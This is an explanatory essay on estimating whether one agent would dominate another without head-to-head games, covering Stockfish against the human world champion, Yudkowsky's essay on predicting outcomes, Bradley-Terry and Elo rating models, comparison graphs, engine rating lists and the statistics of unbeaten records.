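# Inferring that one agent would dominate another without any head-to-head record

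## What it means to say that one agent would beat another it has never met

People often have to judge how two contestants would fare against each other when the two have never met. Boxing fans compare champions of different decades, doctors compare two drugs that no trial has tested against each other, and generals assess an army they have not yet fought. Because there is no head-to-head record, meaning results of contests between the two, they have to make an indirect comparison, which is an estimate based on other results. Writers who argue that AI would defeat humanity also reason this way, often with chess as their model. Chess illustrates this reasoning well because its players have kept careful records for well over a century.

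### An unplayed match

One example is Stockfish 19, the newest version of the strongest chess program, against the human world champion. In early December 2026 the champion is Gukesh Dommaraju of India, who is defending his title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan (ChessBase, *World Championship Match*, 2026). He may soon lose it, since he was two points down with five games left (ChessBase, *World Championship Game 9*, 2026) and drew the next game (Lichess, *WCC 2026 Round 10*, 2026). Whoever wins the match, nobody would change their bet on Stockfish.

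The claim is about games played at the time limits of the title match, which Lichess' *FIDE World Chess Championship 2026 • Game 1* lists as 120 minutes for the first 40 moves and 30 minutes for the rest, with 30 extra seconds a move from move 41. The limits matter because changing them can change who wins. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5–3, but it built that lead in fast games. Anand scored 1½–½ in the two games at tournament speed.

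Almost everyone who follows chess would still back Stockfish heavily. Its developers wrote that the previous version, Stockfish 18, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. Yet the last major match between a world champion and a program took place twenty years ago, when Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in Bonn, and neither of them would play in such a match today.

Some of the confidence comes from matches between people and programs. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat the program Deep Thought in both their games in 1989 and beat its successor, Deep Blue, 4–2 in 1996. In 1997 an improved Deep Blue beat him 3½–2½. Three matches in 2002 and 2003 were tied. In 2005 a purpose-built machine, Hydra, beat Michael Adams, seventh in the world, 5½–½. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions came that November.

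The rest of the evidence comes from games that programs have since played against weaker humans and each other. In 2009 a program on a 528 MHz mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, while Deep Blue had examined 200 million. Stockfish's developers test each new version against the previous one and report the gain in Elo points, the standard unit of chess strength, on which a lead of 400 means expected odds of 10 to 1. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points on version 15, and versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 on the version before. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 and won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost (a pair is two games from the same opening, with the colors swapped). By comparison, the average rating of the ten best active humans rose by 43 points from 2000 to 2014.

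That comparison is inexact because no human took part in the Stockfish tests and nobody has calibrated the rating lists for programs against those for people. A point on one list need not equal a point on the other. Treating the tests as evidence about Gukesh's chances means assuming that a program that gets better at beating programs also gets better at beating people, or at least doesn't get worse at it.

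### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

This confidence is odd, because few of the people who hold it could say what Stockfish would play on move 20. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, took up the puzzle in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess in any given position would be the same for both. What, then, does he believe when he believes that Kasparov is the better player?

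His answer is that the belief is a prediction about how the game will end, namely in a win for Kasparov rather than a draw or a win for Mr. G. The prediction is vague, because an enormous number of final positions are wins for Kasparov. It is still a real prediction, because a vast number of other final positions would refute it.

Yudkowsky compares this with a ride to the airport through a strange city. The passenger cannot tell whether the friend who is driving will turn left or right at the next corner, but can tell that the car will end up at the airport. With most forecasts, the method that predicts the outcome also predicts the steps along the way. If a coin shows heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, the arithmetic that gives heads after a hundred minutes also gives tails at minute 37. The passenger doesn't even need to know where the ride started, but does need to know that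 the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city.

A thermostat allows the same sort of forecast. If it is set to 20 degrees, it is easy to predict the room's temperature tonight, but not when the heating will switch on. We can ignore the weather when predicting the temperature because the thermostat responds to whatever the weather does.

Unlike the thermostat and the driver, Kasparov has an opponent, Mr. G, who is trying to stop him. Mr. G also wants to win, plans well, and knows chess, so everything the passenger had to know about the driver is true of both players. If we knew only that, we would have to predict that both of them win. To predict that Kasparov wins, we also have to know that he does these things *better*, which Yudkowsky says he can't see in the moves.

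His belief that Kasparov is the better player comes from the record. Kasparov was world champion for fifteen years, and in 1999 he reached the highest rating anyone had achieved. Describing Mr. G as "not in the running for world champion" also summarizes his record against other grandmasters. The essay explains very well what a belief in someone's superiority predicts, but it explains much less about where such a belief comes from, which is the harder part when the match hasn't been played.

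### Putting a number on it

Yudkowsky measures how much better Kasparov is by the probability we should assign to a Kasparov win. A few related quantities make this *win probability* easier to work with.

Suppose, leaving draws aside for now, that A has a 0.8 chance of beating B. A's *odds* are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. Its *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.39. B's odds are 1 to 4 and its log-odds are about −1.39. Evenly matched players have log-odds of zero.

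Log-odds are useful because differences between the strongest claims look small in percentages. Going from a 50% chance to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log-odds. Going from 89% to 99% is also ten percentage points, but it adds about 2.5, which is about six times as much.

Many chess games end in draws, which give each player half a point, so a player's *expected score* is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. With a 0.6 chance of winning, 0.3 of drawing and 0.1 of losing, the odds of a win against a loss are 6 to 1 and the expected score is 0.75. A player's expected score can be much higher than the chance of winning. Sindarov's two-point lead over Gukesh after ten games came from two wins and eight draws. If those proportions were also his chances in the next game, his expected score would be 0.6 and his chance of winning only 0.2.

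Chess is also a *zero-sum contest*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The two scores in a game always add up to 1, so if A's expected score is 0.75, B's is 0.25. Wars are not quite zero-sum, since both sides can end up worse off than they began.

### Three things the claim can mean

Someone who says that A would dominate B may mean any of the following:

1. A would win more often than not.
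2. A would win nearly always.
3. A would win whatever B does, even after B has studied A.

Strictly, one agent dominates another if it wins nearly every contest between them under the stated conditions. In conversation, people often switch between this meaning and weaker ones, but evidence that is sufficient for the weakest claim can give almost no support to the strongest.

Showing that A wins more often than not requires only the sign of the log-odds, but even that takes more games than people tend to think. In Bonn, Deep Fritz won two games against Kramnik and drew four. If the two had been equally likely to win any decisive game, Deep Fritz would still have won both one time in four. Hydra's five wins and a draw against Adams are better evidence, because on the same assumption Hydra would have won all five decisive games only one time in 32.

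Showing that A would nearly always win also requires knowing the size of the gap. The Bonn match, if anything, is evidence against such a large gap, since the champion drew four of the six games. A clean sweep is better evidence, but it still has limits. In June 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won all 32 games. A player with a 91% chance of winning each game would do that about one time in twenty, so the sweep alone cannot distinguish a very strong favorite from a near-certain winner. The old matches therefore cannot establish that today's program would win nearly every game against today's champion. That claim has to rest on the two decades of improvement since Bonn, nearly all of it measured without strong human opponents.

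The claim that A would win whatever B does is different again, because it covers games that nobody has thought of playing. The relevant evidence is A's record against opponents who looked for its weaknesses. Before his 2002 match against Deep Fritz, Kramnik had several months to practice against a copy of the program, whose code had been frozen. He won two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages too distant for its search to find, and the match ended 4–4. In 2006 he again had a copy beforehand and aimed for slow positional games, but he won none. Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games in 1997, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his, so his defeat is little evidence about how he would have done if well prepared.

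Anyone can download Stockfish for free, so Gukesh could prepare against it for as long as he liked. No human is known to have found a reliable way to beat it, which is some evidence that such a way isn't easy to find. The evidence would be stronger if top players spent their time looking for one, but they mostly use Stockfish to analyze their own games.

Only a proof covers every possible reply. El Ajedrecista, an early Spanish chess machine, played only the ending of king and rook against a lone king, using a fixed procedure that forces checkmate. In 1951 it checkmated the grandmaster Savielly Tartakower, whose skill made no difference because no move could have saved him. Nobody has such a proof for Stockfish and the full game. Most experts think that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, Gukesh could draw by playing the right moves, and the claim that Stockfish wins whatever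 he does is, taken literally, false. A more useful claim would be that Stockfish beats any moves he could actually find, which depends on his ability as well as the program's.

### Results, and an assumption that carries them over

Every indirect inference combines a body of results with an assumption that extends them to a match nobody has played. In Yudkowsky's story, the results are the two men's records against other grandmasters, and the assumption is that the player with the better record will also do better against the other man.

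More results do not make up for a lack of reason to think they apply to a new opponent. Another million games between Stockfish 19 and Stockfish 18 would measure the gap between those two programs very precisely, but would not show whether that gap predicts anything about results against a human. In Hamburg in 1985, Kasparov beat all 32 computers he played. Anyone who concluded from this that he would go on beating computers was also assuming that future computers would be much like those 32, and twelve years later he lost a match to one.

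The bet on Stockfish is safer than that one was because it depends on a weaker assumption. By 2006 programs were already winning matches against the best humans, so Stockfish would be the favorite today even if only a small part of its gains against other programs carried over to humans. More of those gains would have to carry over for it to win nearly every game, and more still if the inference started from programs that lost to champions. Such inferences all combine evidence with an assumption, whether the evidence is results against shared opponents, test scores, handicap matches, counts of resources such as troops or computing power, or a mathematical proof. With a proof, the assumption is little more than that both sides will follow the rules.

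## How rating models turn a chain of results into a win probability

Rating models put the assumption that carries results over to an unplayed match into an equation. Most of them use the *Bradley-Terry model* or something close to it. The model gives each player a single number, the player's strength, and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between the two strengths. If A's strength is *a* and B's is *b*, then

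log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b*

and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formulated it again in 1952 (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). Zermelo wanted a fair way to score chess tournaments in which some players had played more games than others.

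Strengths can't be observed directly, so they are usually estimated by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the actual results most probable. At those strengths, each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The model gives each player the same strength against every opponent, so it cannot represent a player who does well against attackers and badly against defenders.

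### Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill

Arpad Elo, an American physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that chess players know. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970. In the form most websites use today, an Elo rating is a running estimate of Bradley-Terry strength on a larger scale. Since 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. To allow for draws, the formula gives an expected score:

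A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

After each game the rating moves by a fraction of the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how fast ratings change. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. Suppose K is 20 and A is rated 400 points above B. A's expected score is 10/11, so A gains 1.8 points for a win and loses 18.2 for a defeat. If A wins ten games for every loss, the points gained and lost cancel out and the rating stays the same. If A wins more often, the rating rises until the expected score matches A's results.

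An Elo rating doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Glicko, developed by the statistician Mark Glickman in the 1990s, adds a rating deviation for each player that measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation shrinks as the player plays and grows while the player is away. A player's rating changes more after each game when it is uncertain, and a result counts for less when the opponent's rating is uncertain. Uncertainty also moves predictions closer to even odds. Under Elo, a 400-point lead always means odds of 10 to 1, but if the opponent is a newcomer with Glickman's standard starting deviation of 350, Glicko's odds are about 4.7 to 1. A later version, Glicko-2, also tracks how erratic a player's results are. Lichess reports that Glicko-1 predicts results better than Elo does, and that Glicko-2 does better still.

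Microsoft researchers built TrueSkill to match players on the company's Xbox Live service. It too keeps an uncertainty for each player, and it can handle teams and games with many players. It replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a normal curve. In this model, each player's performance varies from game to game around an average, following a bell curve, and whoever performs better wins. Elo himself used a normal curve at first. The choice of curve barely affects predictions for well-matched players but greatly affects lopsided predictions, as the next example shows.

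### Odds multiply along a chain

Suppose A has beaten B 100 times and lost 10 times, and B has the same record against C. A and C have never met. The Bradley-Terry model still gives a prediction, because

(*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *c*

The log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C add up to the log-odds of A beating C, because B's strength cancels out. The odds therefore multiply. If A is a 10-to-1 favorite over B, and B is a 10-to-1 favorite over C, each pairing has log-odds of 2.30. These sum to 4.61, so A is a 100-to-1 favorite over C, with a 99.0% chance of winning. In Elo terms, two 400-point gaps add up to an 800-point gap.

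How precise is that figure? If a pair has played *n* games and one side wins each with probability *p*, the variance of the observed share of wins is *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. Converting shares into log-odds stretches small errors by a factor of 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*)). The variance of the log-odds is therefore about 1 / (*np*(1 − *p*)), which works out as

1 / wins + 1 / losses

For each link, the variance is 1/100 + 1/10 = 0.11. Nearly all of it comes from the 10 losses, because upsets are rare and their number is the least certain part. The games in the two links are independent, so the variances add up to 0.22, giving a standard error of √0.22 = 0.47. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the log-odds estimate of 4.61. This corresponds to odds of 40 to 1 up to 251 to 1, or win probabilities from about 97.6% to 99.6%.

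This interval covers only chance in the results. It shows how far the estimate might have moved if the same 220 games had gone a little differently, assuming the model is true. Ten times as many games with the same proportions would narrow it to between 98.7% and 99.3%, but they would provide no further evidence that log-odds add up for these three players. The data can't test that assumption, because with three players the model estimates two differences from two win rates and fits perfectly whatever the results are.

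The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about which model to use. A normal-curve model without draws fits both links in the same 220 games just as perfectly, but it makes A about a 263-to-1 favorite over C, which is outside the interval. To find out which prediction is better, we would need games between A and C, or other games with similarly large rating gaps.

If we trust the model, the chain also gives a more precise estimate than the same number of direct games. If A and C played each other 220 times and the true odds were 100 to 1, C would win only about twice, which is too few wins to estimate a rate well. The variance would be about 0.46, more than double that of the chain. But direct games would let us check the model, because their results don't depend on the assumption that rating gaps add along the chain.

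### Who has to have played whom

With more than three players, it helps to draw the *comparison graph*, in which each player is a point and a line connects any two that have played each other.

If the graph is in two separate pieces, the ratings have no common scale. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can then rank a player in one group against a player in the other. Adding 500 points to everyone in one group would not change the prediction for any game already played. Lichess similarly warns its users that its ratings compare players only within one pool.

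A single chain of results is enough to connect two agents, provided that each link contains wins in both directions. The rating gap between the two agents is then the sum of the gaps along the chain. Chance errors partly cancel because they are as likely to be high as low, so in a chain of similar links the standard error grows only with the square root of the length. An error that every link shares grows in proportion to the length. For example, if a chain has ten links of 100 points each, but each should count for only 70 against the opponent we care about, the chain gives a gap of 1,000 points when the right answer is 700.

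Real graphs usually have many routes between two players. We can combine them by treating the graph as an electrical circuit, where players are junctions and each pair that has met is connected by a resistor whose resistance is the variance of that link. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) gives the usual circuit rules. Resistances in series add up, as the two variances of 0.11 did. For resistors in parallel, the conductances (one divided by the resistance) add up.

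Suppose A also beat another player, D, 100–10, and D beat C 100–10. The route through D has a resistance of 0.22, like the route through B. Together the two routes have a conductance of 1/0.22 + 1/0.22, which halves the *effective resistance* between A and C to 0.11. The 95% interval for A's chances narrows to between 98.1% and 99.5%. Averaging two independent estimates would give the same result. Adding a comparison anywhere in the graph can never raise the effective resistance.

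The resistor picture also shows which games are most informative. A link's conductance is *np*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of games and *p* is one player's chance of winning. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the players are evenly matched, so one even game carries as much information as about 25 games at odds of 100 to 1. Bong and Rinaldo include the same factor in their error bounds, so a link between very unequal players contributes little even if it looks prominent on the graph.

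### Why the circuit gives the right answer

Series and parallel rules can't simplify every circuit, so a general result needs a proof. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved one in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* for the case where every linked pair plays the same number of games, *k*. They give each link a resistance of 1 and handle unequal players separately, by assuming that no player's odds against another exceed some number *b*.

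One method first converts each pair's record into log-odds, which serve as a noisy measurement of the difference between the two strengths. These measurements are usually slightly inconsistent, since going from A to C through B won't give quite the same gap as going through D. The method therefore picks the strengths that minimize the sum of the squared discrepancies between the measured differences and the differences those strengths imply.

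The proof tracks how errors pass through these steps. When *k* is large, every pair's share of wins is very likely close to its true probability. The error in a link's log-odds is then nearly proportional to the error in its share of wins, with a remainder that shrinks faster than that error as *k* grows. For any two players A and C, the error in the estimated gap between them is a weighted sum of the errors in all the links. The weight of each link is the current that would flow through it if we fed one unit of current into the circuit at A and drew it out at C.

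In the example with B and D, half of the current takes each route, so all four links have a weight of one half. For independent errors, we multiply each link's variance by its squared weight and add the results, which gives 4 × ¼ × 0.11 = 0.11, as before. In a circuit, the same sum (squared current times resistance, over all the resistors) is the power dissipated as heat, and for one unit of current it equals the effective resistance. The typical error in the gap between two players is therefore proportional to the square root of the effective resistance between them, divided by the square root of *k*.

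Hendrickx and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better. For any graph and any method, some set of player strengths gives an average error at least of the order of the square root of the average resistance divided by *k*. The two bounds differ in how they depend on *b*, so the theory is less exact for very unequal players. The proof covers only large *k*, but in simulations the error fell in proportion to 1/√*k* even when *k* was small.

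The shape of the graph can matter as much as the number of games. If *n* players form a single line, the error bound grows with the square root of *n*. If they have all played one common opponent and nobody else, any two of them are only two links apart, so the bound doesn't grow, and it doesn't grow for a well-connected random graph either. For a barbell, which is two clusters joined by a long line, the bound grows as fast as it does for a single line, even though most players have met everyone in their own cluster.

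Chen's results are encouraging for comparisons across generations. He studied players arranged along a line who meet only those within a certain distance, much as boxers meet only boxers of roughly their own era. Once that distance is about the square root of the number of players, comparing two players at opposite ends is nearly as easy as comparing neighbors, at least as far as random error is concerned. With 10,000 players, each would have to be able to meet others up to about 100 places away.

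### What the 2026 result adds

The method of Hendrickx and colleagues needs plenty of games on every link, because a pair whose record is 3–0 has no finite log-odds. Rating lists instead use maximum likelihood, which still works with a few such pairs. Earlier error bounds for maximum likelihood required conditions that were hard to check or that failed when some players had far more games than others. In October 2026 Han and colleagues removed those conditions, though they still assume a bounded range of strengths and a graph that is well enough connected overall.

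Their bound on the error for a pair has two parts. One is the square root of the effective resistance between the two players, as before. The other depends on how well connected the whole graph is and is the same for every pair. Both are multiplied by factors that grow slowly with the number of players.

To show that the second part is real, they analyzed two players who have never met but share all their opponents, the classic indirect comparison. Each plays *L* games against each shared opponent. One is a 2-to-1 favorite against all of them and the other a 2-to-1 underdog, so the true odds between the two are 4 to 1. As opponents are added, there are more parallel routes between the players and the effective resistance falls toward zero, but the estimated log-odds remain too high by about 3 / (4*L*) on average. This is because each new opponent brings not only new games but also an unknown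 strength that has to be estimated from just 2*L* games.

With 2,046 shared opponents, this bias is larger than the typical chance error until *L* reaches about 200 games per opponent. The bias is small in absolute terms, since at 50 games per opponent it would turn odds of 4 to 1 into about 4.06 to 1. But in this example it always exaggerates the favorite's lead, and the usual error bars don't include it. Han and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulations where they gave 20 players in a field of 8,192 far more opponents than the rest. The estimates for those 20 became much more accurate, but the 95% intervals for gaps between them contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time.

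They also built a graph from men's professional tennis between 1980 and 2024, with 1,076 players and 124,005 matches, in which only 63,314 of about 578,000 possible pairs had met. For this test, they simulated the match results from the Bradley-Terry model, with every player's strength fixed for an entire career. The standard error of the gap in strength between two players ranged from 0.095 to 0.638 in log-odds, or roughly 16 to 111 Elo points. If real tennis fit those assumptions, there would be enough data to compare a champion of the 1980s with one of the 2020s.

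### How chess programs got their ratings

Chess has two big clusters of players, people and programs, with few games between them, and the organizations that rate programs have known from the start that this is a problem. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which began publishing the best-known early list in 1984, explained in an FAQ from about 1995 that games between computers give only relative ratings. To set the level, it had played "several hundred games" between computers and people in serious tournaments and matched the list to the Swedish human scale. It noted that American ratings ran about 150 points higher for the same players. The list contained 41,088 games by then. The SSDF also wrote that meaningful games against people were becoming harder to arrange as programs improved.

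Some of the human results survive in *Dedicated Chess Machine Elo vs Human Elo, a least squares analysis*, a 2019 thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, where JayRod posted the results of chess computers against people in Europe between 1987 and 1991. The 14 entries cover 15 to 28 games each, 309 in all. The strongest machines performed at 2217 against people, roughly the level at which players start to earn master titles. Across the entries, the SSDF ratings correlate with the ratings against people at 0.80.

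If chance were the only source of error, 309 games between evenly matched opponents would determine the offset between two rating pools to within about 40 points either way. But that offset is for microcomputers of the late 1980s. Applying it to Stockfish assumes that, over a range of well over a thousand points, each point gained against other programs equals a point gained against people.

The SSDF's corrections suggest that the ratings chess programs earn against each other can overstate their strength against people. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists seven adjustments made to bring the association's ratings into line with human ones, five between 1985 and 1988, one in 1989 and one in 2000. All seven lowered the ratings, by about 280 points in total. The last took 100 points off the whole list because the top programs were rated too high compared with people. The early cuts may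 only have corrected a bad starting level, but the last one came after years of programs raising their ratings by beating each other.

JayRod's figures are some evidence that a uniform cut was the wrong correction. On average, the old machines performed about 90 points above their SSDF ratings when they played people. If those ratings come from a list published after 2000, as they probably do, the cut that brought the top programs down to a realistic level also made the old machines' ratings too low. In that case the ratings were too far apart, and lowering them all by the same amount could not have corrected both ends of the scale.

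The published margins don't include this kind of error. Mephisto Polgar, a computer on the SSDF list, had a rating of 1973 after 1,693 games, with a margin of 17 points either way. That margin applies to its rating relative to other computers. In 2000 the association shifted the entire list by about six times that margin.

Two of today's main lists, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), date from 2005, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* page. That is five years after the SSDF's last listed adjustment of its ratings to human ones. The SSDF's list kept growing, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers. Those games reduce the uncertainty in the programs' ratings relative to one another, but not in the comparison with humans, which still depends on a small number of old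 games between programs and people. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* warns users that engine ratings rest purely on games between computers.

### One program, two ratings

Rating lists can disagree about the same program even when only engines play. In *Real engine ELO*, another TalkChess thread, De Billoëz (2026) asked why Stockfish 17.1 has almost 3800 points on CCRL's list for blitz (very fast games) but 3600 on its list for slower ones. He thought at least one of the numbers had to be wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, replied that the ratings belong to two unconnected pools, since the testers have never played games to link them. Each list can be right about the gaps between its own members. Longer thinking time also narrows the gaps between engines, because the weaker ones make fewer mistakes for the stronger ones to punish.

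Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several engines, wrote in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* (2020) that the CCRL and CEGT lists roughly agree near 3500, but that CCRL's ratings are 200 to 250 points higher for most engines at the level of a strong amateur. If the lists differed only in their zero points, the difference would be the same at every level. Kaufman attributed the difference to the software that turns results into ratings, BayesElo for CCRL and Ordo for CEGT. If he is right, the size of a large rating gap between two engines depends on the choice of statistical package, and a 200-point change multiplies the odds by about three.

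Other members of the forum compared the lists with the few results available against humans. Deep Fritz 10, Kramnik's opponent in Bonn, was rated 2830 on CCRL and 2659 on CEGT. Rebel Century was rated 2543 and 2379, although in 2001 it had drawn a four-game match with Loek van Wely, whose human rating was 2714. CCRL is closer to the human results in both cases, but both lists put Rebel Century well below van Wely, though four games can't settle much.

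Kominek also described an experiment in which a thin chain of results produced badly misleading ratings. He limited engines to a fixed number of positions per move. Up to about 262,000 positions, every engine played every other one within about 1,000 points of it. Above that, up to 537 million positions, each version of Stockfish played only against itself with a different limit. The resulting ratings for Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while those for versions 12 to 15.1, which are much stronger, leveled off around 3600. Version 10 was also rated above version 11, but when Kominek later played the two against each other at the highest limit, version 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475.

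Some of the links in that chain were matches of 648 games, so the stated error bars would have looked small. The mistake was to assume that a gap between two settings of one program means the same as a gap between two programs. Newer versions are better at holding a draw against a stronger opponent, even a stronger copy of themselves, which compresses the gaps between their settings. Kominek's lesson was to keep many cross-connections between versions, because without them systematic errors can be much larger than the error bars. The Stockfish developers' tests of successive releases also form a chain, but public rating lists add many cross-connections.

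### From Bonn to Stockfish

Several people have tried to convert engine rating points into human ones. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a thread from the days of Stockfish 7, Kai Laskos used a rule of thumb that one CCRL point equals 0.70 of a FIDE point, with the two scales equal at 2800. He suspected that the rate had fallen to between 0.40 and 0.50 for the top engines.

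Online play offers a newer way to compare engine and human ratings. A poster in the TalkChess thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* reported that the engine Zahak had about 2400 points on Lichess and 3270 on CCRL. Computer Chess Index (2026), a rating list that runs bots on Lichess to connect the two scales, estimates that one of its points is worth about 0.55 of a Lichess point, though its developers warn that the scales aren't directly comparable. These rates all suggest that engine lists show larger rating gaps than human scales do. Their rough agreement is weak evidence, however, because they come from different lists, different human scales and very different opponents (many bots on Lichess mostly play other bots).

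We can use these rates to build a chain from today's champion to Stockfish. We assume the champion is as strong as Kramnik was in 2006. Deep Fritz's 4–2 win over Kramnik corresponds to a lead of about 120 points, with a standard error of about 75 because the match had only six games. Stockfish 17.1 is rated 3600 on CCRL and Deep Fritz 2830, which adds another 770 points. The win probability then depends on how much of those 770 points carries over to games against people.

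| Human points per engine point | Stockfish's lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 890 | 168 to 1 | 99.4% |
| 0.70 | 659 | 44 to 1 | 97.8% |
| 0.50 | 505 | 18 to 1 | 94.8% |
| 0.25 | 312 | 6 to 1 | 85.8% |

Even a rate of 0.25, lower than anyone has proposed, would leave Stockfish a heavy favorite. The rate has more effect on whether it would win nearly every game. If Stockfish never lost, an expected score of 94.8% would mean about one draw in ten games, while 85.8% would mean more than one in four.

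Better data would not be hard to collect. In *CCRL scaling versus human player*, xr_a_y asked on TalkChess for strong players willing to play engines rated 2200 to 2700. Engines in that range are suitable because close games give the most information. A hundred games between evenly matched opponents would estimate the offset between the human and engine scales at that level with a standard error of about 35 points. Repeating this at several levels would also show how many human rating points correspond to one engine point, up to the strength of the best human players. Above that, the estimate would again have to rely on games between programs.

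## Very large gaps and players who never lose

In every calculation so far, the weaker side has taken some points. Claims of dominance usually concern pairs in which it takes almost none, and rating models handle these pairs worst. If the weaker side has never scored, the models give no finite estimate of the gap.

### Why the best-fitting gap is infinite

Suppose A has played B 60 times and won every game. The table shows how probable that record would be at different gaps.

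| Gap in Elo points | A's chance of winning each game | Chance of 60 wins in 60 games |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.3% |
| 516 | 95.1% | 5% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 55% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

When a player has never lost, a larger rating gap always fits the record better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. But large gaps all fit about equally well. The record is less than twice as probable with a lead of 1,200 points as with a lead of 800, although the odds of winning a single game are ten times as high.

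The same problem can affect whole groups. Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 proved that finite best-fitting strengths exist only if, however we split the players into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Bong and Rinaldo restate this condition. ISU Sports Analytics' *Win-Loss Models* gives the example of two sports conferences, one of which wins every game against the other. The results then provide no information about how much better that conference is, however many games the teams play within their own conferences.

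A chain of results connects people to Stockfish. People beat the early programs, those programs sometimes beat slightly better ones, and so on up to the present. Draws also count as links. Without this chain, there would be no finite estimate of the gap between Gukesh and Stockfish.

Bong and Rinaldo also worked out when a schedule of games is likely, before any are played, to meet Ford's condition. If everyone plays everyone else, the condition is likely to hold even when the odds of the best player beating the worst grow almost as fast as the number of players. The best player may never lose to the worst, but will lose now and then to players in between. A wide gap is therefore much easier to measure when many players are spread across it.

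Organizations that must publish a rating for an unbeaten player supplement the data with assumptions. In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) describes the rating gap for a perfect score as "necessarily indeterminate" and sets it at a notional 800 points. It also credits every newcomer with two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. A newcomer who wins all five games against 1800-rated opponents therefore gets a score of six out of seven and a rating of 2109.

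Imaginary draws work as a *prior*, an assumption about the gap that we make before seeing the results. The Elo formula gives A a lead of 714 points if we add two imaginary draws to the 60–0 record, and 833 if we add only one. We can't tell from the 60 games which number of draws is better.

### What sixty wins can establish

A perfect record gives a lower bound on the gap. If A's chance of winning each game is *p*, its chance of winning 60 straight is *p*^60, which equals 5% when *p* is 0.951. If A's chance of losing each game were above 4.9%, a 60–0 record would therefore occur less than one time in twenty. So with 95% confidence, A's odds of winning are at least 19.5 to 1 and its lead is at least 516 Elo points. For any perfect record, the 95% upper limit on the chance of losing a game is approximately 3 divided by the number of games.

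Multiplying the number of wins by ten raises the bound by only about 400 points, so 600 wins without a loss would establish a lead of about 920. To establish a lead of 1,200, A would have to win about 3,000 games in a row.

Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo Master, a version of Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, won 60 fast online games against leading professionals and lost none. One more game ended without a result when Chen Yaoye lost his connection. The record shows that Master was far stronger than these players at fast Go. But the bound applies to its average chance of losing across all its opponents, and the best of them may have had a higher chance of beating it.

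It also applies only to fast games. In May 2017 Master played three slow games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won them all. Three wins alone are compatible with a 63% chance of losing each game, so they don't establish that Master was the favorite. To conclude from the fast games that Master would nearly always beat Ke Jie in slow ones, we have to assume that extra time would not have helped him much more than it helped the program.

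There is even less direct evidence about chess. Kramnik won none of his six games in Bonn, but that result alone is compatible with a 39% chance of winning each one.

### How big favorites actually score

Most people who claim that one player would dominate another have no long head-to-head record, so they rely on the rating gap and trust the Elo formula. The statistician Jeff Sonas, who advises FIDE, compared the formula with 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010 in *The Elo rating system* (2011) and found that favorites scored less than expected. His *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (2020) reported larger shortfalls in games from 2017 to 2019, including 22,150 games between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s.

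The last column below converts each actual score back into the gap that would produce it under the Elo formula.

| Games | Rating gap | Formula | Actual score | Gap implied by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players, 2007–10 | 240 | 79.9% | 76% | 200 |
| All players, 2007–10 | 400 | 90.9% | 88.2% | 349 |
| 1900s against 1400s, 2017–19 | about 500 | 94.7% | 86.6% | 324 |
| 1900s against 1100s, 2017–19 | about 800 | 99.0% | 96% | 552 |
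| 1900s against 1000s, 2017–19 | about 900 | 99.4% | 97% | 604 |

In the later games, the implied gap is about two-thirds of the rating gap in all three rows. This suggests that the curve's shape is roughly right but the ratings are too far apart. Sonas reached the same conclusion about the earlier games, which fit the formula well once he multiplied every gap by five-sixths.

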